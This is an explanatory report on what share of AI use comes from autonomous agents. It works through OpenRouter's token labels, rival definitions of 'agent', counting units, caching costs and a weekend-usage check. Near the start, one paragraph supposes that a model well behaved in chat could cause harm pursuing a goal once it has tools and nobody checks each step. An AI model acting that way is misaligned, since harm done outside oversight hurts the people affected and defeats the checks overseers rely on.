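# How much AI use is now autonomous agents: usage data and projections

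## What counts as an agent, and the units used to count AI use

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Agents write and test computer code, search the web, sort email and make reservations. A chatbot, which can run on the same model, answers a person's question and then does nothing until the person types again.

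By some counts, AI use has moved quickly towards agents. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from many customers to models from many companies. In October 2026, traffic that it labels as agentic made up 76% of the text processed through the service, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Because this is a share of text, it doesn't show what share of OpenRouter's customers run agents or what share of jobs agents do. Any claim that most AI use is now agentic depends on the definition of an agent and the unit counted.

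The share of AI use that involves autonomous agents matters for AI risk because a model could behave well in nearly every conversation and still cause harm in pursuit of a goal once it has tools, a long task and nobody checking each step. If harmful behaviour appears only in such situations, a long record of harmless chat is weak evidence of how the model will behave in them, and the danger grows as they become common.

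### A chat exchange and an agent's loop

A programmer whose code fails its tests can paste the error message into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. The model only writes an explanation, perhaps with a corrected line of code. She then opens the file, makes the change and runs the tests herself, and if one still fails, she asks the chatbot again.

She could instead hand the job to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic works through such a case in its documentation for developers, starting from a one-line instruction to fix the failing tests in a particular file. The software around the model sends it that instruction together with some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Then the loop begins:

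1. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The software runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model requests two files, the faulty code and the tests for it. The software sends back their contents.
3. The model requests an edit to the code and then another run of the tests. All three now pass.
4. The model replies with text alone, reporting the repair. Since this reply contains no request for a tool, the loop ends.

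The programmer wrote one message, and the model ran four times and made five tool calls. A tool call is a model's request for software to carry out one action. Because ordinary software carries out the action, a permission check can come between the request and the action. If the user's settings forbid the action, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another route or reports that it cannot continue.

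Nobody fixed the number of steps beforehand. If a test had failed in step 3, the loop would probably have repeated, and a larger job, such as reorganising a whole module, can take dozens of tool calls. Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool, which may take a long time if the instruction is as vague as "improve this codebase".

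GitHub's *The agent loop*, which describes the company's Copilot agent, explains that each pass through the loop is exactly one request to the model, and that every request includes the full history so far: instructions, earlier tool calls and their results. The fourth request in the repair therefore contains nearly everything from the previous three. This repetition is the main reason agents process so much more text than chats do.

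### The units

Companies meter that text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens typically make about 750 English words. Prompt tokens are the text a model receives in a request, including the user's message, standing instructions, earlier conversation, file contents and tool results. Output tokens are the text the model generates, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, adds the two together to measure volume. This total doesn't reflect differences in price, since providers charge much less for cached tokens, which are prompt text the model has already processed in an earlier request.

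Programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), while a person might use a chat window. A program identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters tied to an account. One key may belong to a hobbyist and another to a company whose app serves thousands of people, so the number of keys can be very different from the number of users.

A router such as OpenRouter sits between those programs and the companies that run the models. In 2025 OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 70 providers, so it can compare traffic across rival companies, which no single developer can do. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of each request's time, model and token counts, and of whether the model called a tool, but they had no access to the text itself.

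Two more units, the turn and the session, apply where a company can follow one user's work from start to finish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, defines a turn as the period from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. If the programmer reads the report of the repair and then asks for a further change, she begins a second turn in the same session. Anthropic's documentation for developers, however, uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so the repair above is four turns in the documentation and one in the study. A figure in turns therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

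### Rival definitions of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent, and the disagreement is older than language models. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups. He also quotes a 1994 passage in which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeats a colleague's remark that being asked what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers much as being asked what intelligence is embarrasses everyone else in AI. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) thought that by September 2025 people who build with language models had more or less settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition includes a goal so that the loop has a stopping point. He considered requiring that a user set the goal but decided against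 it, because in some systems one model already sets goals for another.

Outside that circle, definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. OpenAI's definition, which Willison (2025) reproduced from an October 2025 press pack, is a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user, and it doesn't mention tools or loops. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. An AI agent acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed, while agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work for long periods under little supervision. By these definitions, a lone coding agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI, though OpenRouter would label its traffic agentic.

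Two definitions matter most for usage statistics because each has a large body of data behind it. Anthropic defines an agent by its tools, and OpenRouter defines one by its behaviour.

Anthropic defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other services or messaging other agents. It chose this definition partly for practical reasons. Developers can embed Anthropic's ready-made agent in their own programs or build one by calling the API directly. When they build their own, Anthropic receives separate requests that it cannot reliably group into sessions. Each tool call, however, appears within a single request, so the researchers could sample almost a million calls and study each in context without guessing how the customer's system was designed. But they cannot tell whether fifty calls belong to one job or are unrelated.

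Defining agents by tools and actions also sets a low bar. A chatbot that runs one calculation before it answers would seem to qualify, though few people would call the exchange autonomous. Anthropic deals with this by treating autonomy as a separate quantity, which it estimates for each tool call on a scale from 1 to 10. This seems better than including independence in the definition, as OpenAI does, because that makes it awkward to ask how independent agents are.

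OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) describes how the company labels each API key agentic, human or mixed every month, using signals such as how often the key calls tools, how many turns each conversation has and how quickly one request follows another. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* adds that the label comes from a weighted score of seven signals. Timing can help identify agents because a program doesn't need the time a person takes to read an answer and type a reply.

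This method can catch long automated work that a count of single actions would miss, but it gives each key one label for the whole month and applies that label to all the key's tokens. If a developer uses one key for both a coding agent and ordinary questions, her questions count as agentic when the agent dominates, and the whole key goes into the mixed group when the signals balance. Tom's Hardware points out that the lead of agents over humans depends on how one divides that group. A key can also change category from one month to the next, and all its tokens move with it, so some of the growth in agentic tokens may come from keys crossing a threshold. Outsiders cannot work out how much without the weights and cut-offs.

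The two definitions will often agree. A programmer running Claude Code all day is using an agent by either one. They differ on borderline cases. The chatbot that does one calculation is an agent by Anthropic's definition, but OpenRouter would probably label its key human if people were typing the questions. A script that feeds ten thousand customer reviews to a model for sorting, with no tools, is not an agent by Anthropic's definition. On OpenRouter, its rapid requests would push the score towards agentic and its lack of tool calls would push it back, so the result is hard to predict.

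Before OpenRouter published its labels, Aubakirova and colleagues used a narrower test. They measured the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool, and kept these separate from requests that only offered the model a tool. In the repair of the failing tests, this rule would count the first three requests but not the fourth, which ended in plain text. It therefore slightly undercounts agents, while a label on the whole key can overcount them.

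None of these tests requires the agent to work unsupervised. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, and a programmer who reads and approves every step is still using an agent under both definitions. In the usage data, "agentic" means that a model is taking actions, or that the traffic looks as if it is, so the label is a poor measure of how closely people supervise the model.

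### Three shares from one set of activity

Even once "agent" is defined, agents' share of AI use depends on the unit used to count it. Suppose 100 people use AI one afternoon. Ninety-nine each send one chat request of 5,000 tokens, including both prompt and answer. The other person starts an agent that makes 50 requests totalling 2,000,000 tokens.

| Unit | Chat | Agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
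| People | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Requests | 99 | 50 | about 34% |
| Tokens | 495,000 | 2,000,000 | about 80% |

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The agent averages 40,000 tokens per request. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request on OpenRouter, counting both chats and agents, was over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, and that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 prompt tokens.

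Agents could account for 80% of AI use by one measure and 1% by another at the same time. Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026), an article on OpenRouter's data, cautions that agents using five times as many tokens as humans does not mean there are five agents for every person, and that a person may still have requested the automated work. Token counts also don't show whether the work succeeded.

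The units also respond differently when agent use grows. If five of the hundred people start such agents instead of one, the share of people rises from 1% to 5%, the share of requests to about 72% and the share of tokens to about 95%. If there is still only one agent user but that agent runs five times as long, using 10,000,000 tokens, the request and token shares rise to the same levels while the share of people stays at 1%. A rising token share can therefore come from wider adoption or from heavier use by existing users, and only a count of people or accounts can separate the two. Once the token share is this high, it also can't rise much further, however fast agent use is still growing.

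Counting tool calls gives yet another result. If each of the agent's requests except the last called one tool, the agent made all 49 of the afternoon's tool calls, a share of 100%. A sample of tool calls, like Anthropic's, therefore cannot show how much agent use there is compared with chat. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample also gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps, since a coding agent that edits files repeatedly makes more calls than one that reaches its goal in two actions.

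Tokens are a poor unit for the argument about rare situations. An agent that rereads a long file at every step uses far more tokens than one working from a short file, without facing any more choices. The 49 tool calls are a better measure, since each marks a point where the model selected an action, but the count doesn't show whether a person was checking.

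## OpenRouter: the share of tokens used by agents, 2024 to 2026

Tokens are a poor measure of how many choices agents face, but many public figures on agents' share of AI use are in tokens, and most of those come from OpenRouter. In December 2025, OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released their study of 100 trillion tokens. They had no category for agents, so they inferred a shift towards agents from signs such as longer prompts. In 2026 OpenRouter began to sort its traffic by whether a person or an agent seemed to be behind it. The newer figures show agents using far more tokens than humans by the autumn of 2026, but they also show a much smaller share for agents in late 2025 than the study implied.

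### The study of 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of billions of requests over about two years, and most of their results cover the thirteen months to the end of November 2025. The records did not include the text of the requests, so the researchers used a sample to learn what people used the models for. OpenRouter ran Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, selected at random from customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returned one or more subjects, each with a confidence score. The researchers ignored subjects that scored below 0.5 and merged the rest into broad groups such as programming, translation and roleplay.

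This procedure suits chats better than agents. A thousand characters is about 170 words, or roughly 1% of the 20,000-token prompts that programming requests often reach. An agent's prompt usually opens with the standing instructions of the software around it, so the classifier may often have labelled the software instead of the task. If someone asked a coding agent to tidy a folder of invoices, the request could easily have been labelled as programming. The sample also excludes all customers who chose privacy over the discount, probably including many large companies.

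One of several signs in the study that agents were spreading is the rise of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their share of tokens went from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by November. But this figure covers all the text that passes through such models, including ordinary requests such as asking for a recipe. The big developers also released several new reasoning models that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so customers who moved to the newest model would have raised the share even if they used it the same way as the old one.

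Requests also grew longer. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt went from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while the average output went from about 150 to 400. That fits an agent's loop, in which every request carries the whole history and gets a short reply. It also fits a person who uploads a long contract and asks one question about it, and Aubakirova and colleagues themselves mention documents and transcripts among the material that fills these prompts. (Their average for prompt and output combined is just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025. That can't be right for the same weeks if prompts alone averaged 6,000, but both measures rise steeply.)

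Programming rose from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% in the last weeks of the study. The starting figure is uncertain because OpenRouter had consistent topic labels only from May 2025. The rise of programming and the growth in prompt length are largely one trend, since programming prompts grew much longer while prompts on other subjects stayed short. Programming tokens also include use without agents, such as when a programmer pastes an error message into a chat window.

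Tool calls are more direct evidence of agent use. The share of tokens in requests that ended with a tool call rose through 2025, though Aubakirova and colleagues show this in a chart without giving start and end figures. Early in the year, most of these tokens went through a handful of models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two generations of Anthropic's Claude. By the autumn, people were also using models from several other companies this way. A model that calls a tool is taking an action, so the rise is hard to explain without some growth in agents, but it doesn't show how large their share had become.

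### Was the median request part of a loop?

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from these signs that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop rather than a simple question. That would require at least half of all requests to come from such loops. Their evidence consists of averages and shares of tokens, which can't establish this because a minority of very long requests can supply most of the tokens.

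Programming prompts in the study were three to four times as long as general ones, so by a rough estimate, programming could supply half of all tokens with a fifth to a quarter of requests. For example, 25 programming requests of 15,000 tokens each use as many tokens as 75 other requests of 5,000 each. Even if agents sent every programming request, they would also have had to send about a third of the others to account for half of all requests. Many of the others were roleplay, in which a person typically chats with a fictional character. Roleplay came close to programming in total tokens in the study's comparison of topics, and if its requests were shorter, there were probably more of them.

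In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, Chris Clark, OpenRouter's co-founder and chief operating officer, said that the share of requests to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool call had risen from under 5% to well over 25% in twelve months. This count misses the last request of each loop, which was one in four requests in the example of repairing failing tests. If that were typical, 25% would mean that loops produced about a third of requests. That is a large increase in a year, but still less than half. The share across all models was probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers favoured Anthropic's models for programming.

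OpenRouter's later labels are stronger evidence against the claim. According to EconoTimes, agentic keys used 8% of tokens in October 2025, a month before the study's window closed. Agents' requests tend to be longer than average, so their share of requests was presumably even smaller. The two methods measure different things, though. A programmer who reads and approves each step of a coding agent leaves human-length pauses between requests, so her key might land in the mixed group, which may have been large in 2025. Still, agents seem unlikely to have sent the median request when agentic keys used so small a share of tokens.

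A few lines after making the claim, Aubakirova and colleagues write more cautiously that agentic inference will take over the majority "soon enough, if not already". That version has held up better, since agentic keys used about 80% of tokens by late September 2026. At that share they also send most requests, unless their requests are on average more than four times as long as everyone else's. Programming requests were three to four times as long as others in 2025, so the claim about the median is plausible for OpenRouter today. To settle it, OpenRouter would have to publish a count of requests by type of key.

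### How a key gets its label

The 2026 figures are based on a weighted score, not on topics or prompt length. OpenRouter scores each API key every month and uses the result to classify the key as agentic, mixed or human. The published accounts name only three of the score's seven signals: tool calls, turns and the time between requests.

Three invented keys show how this works. The first ends 70% of its requests with a tool call, holds conversations of 40 turns and sends each request three seconds after the last reply, so it would surely count as agentic. The second never calls a tool, and its conversations last four turns with a minute or two between turns, so it would count as human. The third belongs to a small firm whose staff chat with a model all day and whose agent reconciles the accounts every night. Its averages fall between those of the other two, and whether it counts as mixed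 or agentic depends on the weights.

Each label also covers a whole month, so if the firm sets up its agent on 20 February, its staff's chats from earlier that month may count as agentic.

OpenRouter leaves resellers out of its charts, which probably makes the labels better. One reseller's key can carry traffic from many unrelated customers, so a single label wouldn't describe it well. The exclusion also means that the shares cover only OpenRouter's direct customers, not all the traffic that passes through the service.

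### From 8% to about three-quarters

OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week by late September 2026, according to Peter Walker, the company's head of insights. He gave these figures in a guest article for OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, a newsletter for finance executives.

According to OpenRouter, agentic keys first used more tokens in a day than human keys on 6 February 2026, partway through that climb. Some outlets have put the crossover in 2025, but that conflicts with both this date and the agentic share of 8% that October. Because mixed keys also used some tokens, agentic keys must have had less than half of the total when they drew level with human keys.

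The gap then widened quickly. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that agentic keys went from about 0.51 trillion tokens on the day of the crossover to 7.3 trillion by 10 August, while human keys reached 1.4 trillion. In six months, agents' use grew about 14-fold and humans' use 2.8-fold. The numbers come from Walker's chart, and PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that a16z published the same data in its newsletter on 21 August. For late September, Walker gives about 131 trillion tokens for agents and 18 trillion for humans, a ratio of about seven to one.

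The August chart shows daily amounts averaged over seven days, while the September figures are weekly totals. Comparing 7.3 with 131 directly would therefore wrongly suggest an eighteenfold increase. The table converts everything to trillions of tokens per day. A dash means that the published accounts give no figure.

| Period | Agentic | Human | Mixed | Agentic share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
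| October 2025 | – | – | – | 8% |
| 6 February 2026 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | below 50% |
| 10 August 2026 | 7.3 | 1.4 | – | probably over 65% |
| Late September 2026 | 18.7 | 2.6 | about 2 | about 80% |
| October 2026 | 19.4 | – | – | 76% |

The August share is an estimate that assumes mixed keys used no more tokens in August than in late September. This seems safe because that group was growing too. Tom's Hardware calculates that the group grew 4.7-fold between February and August.

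From February to August, agents' token use doubled about every seven weeks, though Tom's Hardware notes dips in April and July. Over the next seven weeks it rose by a factor of about 2.5. Human use also grew, reaching about five times its February level by late September. Its share of tokens shrank only because agents' use grew much faster.

The October figures are less certain than the others. OpenRouter's own newsletter, dated 8 October, stops at September, so the October figures come from EconoTimes, which reported 790 trillion tokens, up 37% from September, with 76% from agentic keys. That share is lower than late September's 80%. If both shares had the same base, agents' daily use would have risen only about 4% from late September to the October average, while everyone else's rose about 30%. Such a sudden reversal is possible but unlikely, and the two figures probably cover different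 things. For instance, OpenRouter's newsletter charts exclude resellers, while the October total may include them. Some keys may also have changed bands when the new month's labels came in. Either way, agents' share in the autumn of 2026 was about three-quarters to four-fifths.

More recent publications have not extended the series. According to Heffernan in *Industrialising Intelligence*, a report released on 3 November by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures gives agents 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 130.9 trillion tokens a week. Those figures match Walker's from late September to within rounding, so the report's data predate its release.

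According to 凤凰网, Walker attributes the growth to people beginning to let agents run on their own for long periods. That is plausible, but agents' token use would also rise if more people ran short jobs or if each step carried a longer history, and the published totals do not separate these causes.

### How far the sample reaches

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* reports OpenRouter's estimate that its 28 trillion tokens a week were roughly 1% of global inference (all running of trained models). Since then, OpenRouter has grown. By August, agentic keys alone were using about 51 trillion tokens a week, and in October the whole service averaged about 178 trillion. Its share of the world total may have risen, depending on how fast everyone else grew. When Aubakirova and colleagues announced their study in December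 2025, OpenRouter was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025.

OpenRouter's 1% sample could be good enough if its customers resembled other AI users, but they are mostly developers. The figures miss most of the world's ordinary chat because people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in those companies' own apps don't go through OpenRouter. Agents' share is therefore higher on OpenRouter than in AI use as a whole.

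OpenRouter's data also leaves out much of the world's agent traffic, which biases the agent share downward. A programmer with a Claude Code subscription normally connects straight to Anthropic, and a large company with a contract for one developer's models has little need for a router. The missing chat surely matters more for a count of people, since ordinary users vastly outnumber programmers. Either gap could be larger in tokens, and which one is larger can't be determined from OpenRouter's data.

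OpenRouter's customers also changed as agents' share rose. October's total was nearly 25 times January's, so most of that traffic came from customers or uses that were new since the start of the year. Walker's article in OnlyCFO gives some figures for customers who were already there. Tokens grew 18-fold among young AI companies that had spent at least $100 on the platform in September 2025, and about fivefold among large organisations. The service as a whole grew more than 20-fold between January and late September. New customers must have supplied a good part of the growth, and if many of them came to run agents, the agentic share would have risen even if no existing customer had changed habits. The rise in agents' share of OpenRouter's traffic from 8% to 76% therefore probably overstates how much a typical customer's behaviour changed.

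Because the series adds up tokens, one large account can move it. On 6 February, a single customer running 50 billion tokens a day would have made up a tenth of all agentic use. By late September the same customer would have been about 0.3% of it, so a single account affects the recent figures much less than it affects the date of the crossover. One company's decision can also shift the data. In the December study, programming often made up more than 80% of the traffic to models from xAI, the developer of Grok, until late November 2025, when the mix suddenly broadened to include more roleplay and other subjects. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to xAI giving a model away through some consumer apps, which brought in people who weren't developers. A similar giveaway aimed at users of coding agents could raise the agentic share for weeks.

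Errors in the labels would have to be very large to overturn the late September result. If people had produced every token in the mixed group, agents would still have 80% of the total, and their lead over humans would be about four to one instead of about seven to one. If agents had produced all of the mixed tokens, their share would be about 89%. For agents' share to fall below half, about 49 trillion of the 131 trillion weekly tokens on agentic keys, more than a third, would have to come from something other than agents. A developer's occasional chats on a key that mostly runs an agent can't account for that much, because chats are short. Scripts that push documents through a model in bulk are a more serious worry, because they run fast and at high volume without being agents. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell how many of these scripts end up in the agentic band.

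Both a16z and Menlo Ventures are investors in OpenRouter, and both have helped spread these figures. Nothing suggests that this distorted the counts, though it may help explain why the December study claimed more about the median request than its data could support. Repetition is more likely to mislead readers. The newsletters and news articles that give figures of five to one, seven to one or 80% all rely on one company's labels, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

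### A check by day of the week

Data from Ramp, a corporate card company, points in a different direction. Its economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens published a note on 1 December 2026, which Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes. They reasoned that autonomous software keeps working on weekends, so if agents were doing a growing share of the work, businesses' token use would spread more evenly over the week and the weekend's share would rise.

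Token use among Ramp's business customers stayed level from Monday to Friday and dropped sharply at the weekend, much as card spending did. Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card transactions was 6.5%. If activity were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

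This is compatible with OpenRouter's figures because the two measure different things. If an employee starts a coding agent on a Tuesday morning and it finishes by lunchtime, its tokens would count as agentic under OpenRouter's method and as weekday use under Ramp's. Agents could therefore use most of the tokens even if people start nearly all of those agents. Ramp's customers also differ from OpenRouter's, which include hobbyists and small software firms around the world.

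The weekend test has weaknesses too. Sunday use can rise even as its share of the weekly total falls. If a firm's weekly tokens tripled while Sunday's share fell as much as it did on Ramp, Sunday's tokens would still nearly double. Some agents that need no supervision would follow office hours anyway, such as one that answers a firm's customers when they write in. Comparing days also wouldn't reveal an agent that works alone for six hours on a Wednesday.

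Even so, Ramp's result counts somewhat against Walker's explanation that long autonomous runs drove the growth in agents' tokens. If many businesses had agents running for days at a time, some of that work should have happened on Sundays, and Sunday's share should not have fallen as low as it is for card spending. OpenRouter could test this because it records the time of every request and could publish the weekend share for agentic keys alone.

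## Repeated context: why agents use many tokens at low cost

In late September 2026, agents on OpenRouter used about seven times as many tokens as humans, but nearly nine in ten of the agents' tokens were text that the models had processed in an earlier request. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so on a long job the model reads the same instructions and files dozens of times. Providers charge little for these repeated tokens, and excluding them largely eliminates the gap between agent and human use.

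### How the tokens add up

Suppose an agent begins a job with C tokens of context: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the task itself. Each step then adds d tokens to the history, partly the model's own tool call and partly the result that comes back. The first request contains C prompt tokens, the second C + d, the third C + 2d, and the last of N requests C + (N − 1)d. The total number of prompt tokens is

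N·C + d·N(N − 1)/2

The first term is the opening context, which the model reads N times. The second term is the accumulated history. The model reads what the first step added in all N − 1 later requests, what the second step added in N − 2 of them, and so on. Only C + (N − 1)d of the total is new to the model.

If C is 20,000, d is 1,000 and N is 50, the opening context contributes 1,000,000 tokens and the history 1,225,000, totaling 2,225,000. Only 69,000 of these, about 3%, are new. If the model also writes 400 tokens at each step, the average reply length that Aubakirova and colleagues found for all OpenRouter requests in late 2025, its output adds 20,000 tokens, slightly under 1% of the total.

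The numbers are invented, but real agents can come close to them. Tom's Hardware cites a call-centre consultancy that checked its Claude Code agents' logs for September 2026 and found that 96% of the input was old conversation being reread.

The share of new text depends heavily on the number of steps. With the same C and d:

| Steps | Prompt tokens | New prompt tokens | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
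| 10 | 245,000 | 29,000 | 12% |
| 50 | 2,225,000 | 69,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 6,950,000 | 119,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 23,900,000 | 219,000 | 0.9% |

Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles an agent's actions but about triples its prompt tokens. Two separate 50-step jobs use 4.45 million prompt tokens, while a single 100-step job uses 6.95 million. If users merged short jobs into longer ones, agents' token use could therefore grow by more than half with the same number of actions. In practice this growth is limited, because the software around an agent usually replaces old history with a summary when the prompt nears the model's limit.

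A chat follows the same formula, since a chatbot also receives the earlier conversation with each message, but N is small. If the opening message is 1,000 tokens, and the answer and a follow-up question add another 1,000, the two requests total 3,000 prompt tokens, of which 2,000 are new.

### How caching works

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can reply. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so two requests that begin with identical text have identical keys and values for that part. A provider can keep them in memory after the first request and load them for the second. The model then has to process only the new text at the end.

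A cache match has to run unbroken from the start of the prompt. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, each request differs from the last near the beginning, and the model must process nearly everything again. Agents suit caching because each step normally only adds text at the end. Moses Sternstein, who writes a16z's newsletter, describes the pattern, according to PPC Land, as an expensive first pass over the policies, code guidelines or other core material, followed by small additions as the agent works towards its goal.

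Cached tokens are cheaper because the provider skips most of the computation, but they take up memory for as long as the provider keeps them. In Llama 3.1 70B, whose design Meta has published, the keys and values for one token take about a third of a megabyte at ordinary precision. The 69,000 tokens in the last request of the 50-step job would need about 23 gigabytes, roughly a sixth of the memory on an Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip. Many newer models store this data more compactly, but Tom's Hardware reports that it is still outgrowing the fast memory on AI chips, and that a16z links agents' cached tokens to the high demand for such memory.

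Because memory is scarce, providers delete cached data that has gone unused for a while, often after some minutes. A programmer who takes an hour to approve an agent's next step may pay for the model to process the whole history again, while an agent that runs without pauses rarely incurs this charge. Reading from the cache also takes some computation, because the model uses the stored numbers for all earlier tokens to process each new one.

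OpenRouter reports that on current frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new prompt token and a fiftieth as much as an output token. On Claude Sonnet 5, for example, a million tokens cost $0.20 if cached, $2 if new and $10 if output. At those prices the 50-step job costs about $0.77, of which $0.43 is for rereading, $0.14 for new prompt text and $0.20 for output. This excludes the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text the first time. Without caching, the job would cost $4.65. On some newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a cached token now costs only a twentieth as much as a new one.

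### From 60% cached to almost 90%

Cached tokens rose from about 60% of all agents' tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 to just under 90% in September. Longer runs could explain part of the rise, because the share of repeated text grows with the number of steps. But even a ten-step job in the example above is 88% repeated text, so in January providers were probably processing a lot of repeated text as if it were new.

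OpenRouter's figures for individual providers support this. The median provider cached 44% of agents' prompt tokens in January and 85% in September. In January, only 2 of 35 providers cached more than 90%, and both had very little traffic. In September, 11 of 54 did, including OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had the highest share, at about 96%.

The share of uncached tokens is therefore a reasonable measure of new text only when caching works well. In January it also included a lot of old text that providers had failed to cache, so the September figures are a better basis for comparing agents with humans.

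### Seven to one, recomputed

The seven-to-one ratio comes from the last week of September, when agentic keys used about 131 trillion tokens and human keys used 18 trillion. The comparison below leaves out mixed keys, which used about 15 trillion, because OpenRouter has not published a breakdown of their tokens by type.

OpenRouter puts the cached share of agents' tokens at just under 90% for September, and at roughly 87% in a worked example of agent costs. That leaves 10% to 13% uncached, or 13 to 17 trillion tokens a week. For humans, output was about 12% of tokens, and OpenRouter says only that new prompt tokens were the majority, meaning over 50%. So between 62% and 100% of human tokens were uncached, or 11 to 18 trillion a week.

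| Measure, last week of September 2026 | Agents | Humans | Agents relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 131 trillion | 18 trillion | 7.3 times |
| Uncached tokens | 13–17 trillion | 11–18 trillion | 0.7 to 1.5 times |
| Output tokens | about 1.3 trillion | about 2.2 trillion | 0.6 times |
| Cost if all used Claude Sonnet 5 | $60–67 million | $41–53 million | 1.1 to 1.6 times |

Agents and humans use roughly the same number of uncached tokens, and the published figures are too coarse to show which group uses more. Counting the mixed keys with either group could put that group ahead.

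Human use probably accounts for more output tokens than agent use, but rounding in the agent figure makes this uncertain. OpenRouter reports that output makes up around 1% of agents' tokens. If the true share were 1.5%, agents would have produced almost 2 trillion output tokens, just short of the human figure. The two would be equal at about 1.65%.

Despite that lead, agents may have prompted more replies than people did, because a tool call can be very short, while an answer to a person often runs to several paragraphs. If replies to agents averaged 200 tokens and replies to people 600, agents would have received about 6.5 billion replies that week and people 3.6 billion.

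The cost row uses one price list for everyone, although customers choose different models for different work. It still shows how much of agents' lead in tokens comes from rereading context. At identical prices, seven times the tokens would cost at most 1.6 times as much. Lower cache prices would narrow the cost gap further, even if agents did the same work.

The date when agents overtook humans also depends on whether cached tokens are counted. On 6 February, agents and humans each used about 0.5 trillion tokens in total. If agents' cached share was still about 60%, about 0.2 trillion of their tokens were uncached. Humans used at least 0.3 trillion uncached tokens, assuming their mix was the same as in September. So agents were probably still behind in uncached tokens when they first overtook humans in total tokens, and they had only about caught up by the end of September.

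Between those dates, agents' total tokens grew about 37-fold and their uncached tokens grew 9- to 12-fold. New text probably grew faster than uncached tokens, because the February figure includes old text that providers had failed to cache. Sternstein's newsletter also found, according to PPC Land, that cached tokens account for nearly all of the relative growth in token use.

### What customers paid

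From January to mid-November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price of a token fell by 83%. The growth figures come from OpenRouter, via MarketWatch and *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. OpenRouter's overall token total rose less, nearly 25-fold from January to October, presumably because it includes free models and covers a shorter period.

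Spending has been roughly flat since early October. The figures in 聯合新聞網 suggest that the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy as prices fall, is close to one. It fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter so far. At an elasticity of one, a price cut brings in just enough extra use to keep spending constant, so 1.2 fits spending that is nearly flat while token use keeps growing. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) instead says that elasticity is approaching zero.

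Part of the fall in the average price comes from the rise of agents. At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, a million tokens costs about $0.51 with the agents' September mix and at least $2.28 with the human mix. As agents' share of total tokens rises, the average price falls even if list prices stay the same. Better caching also lowers the average price. Raising the cached share from 60% to 87%, with output held at 1%, cuts the cost of a million agent tokens from $1.00 to $0.51.

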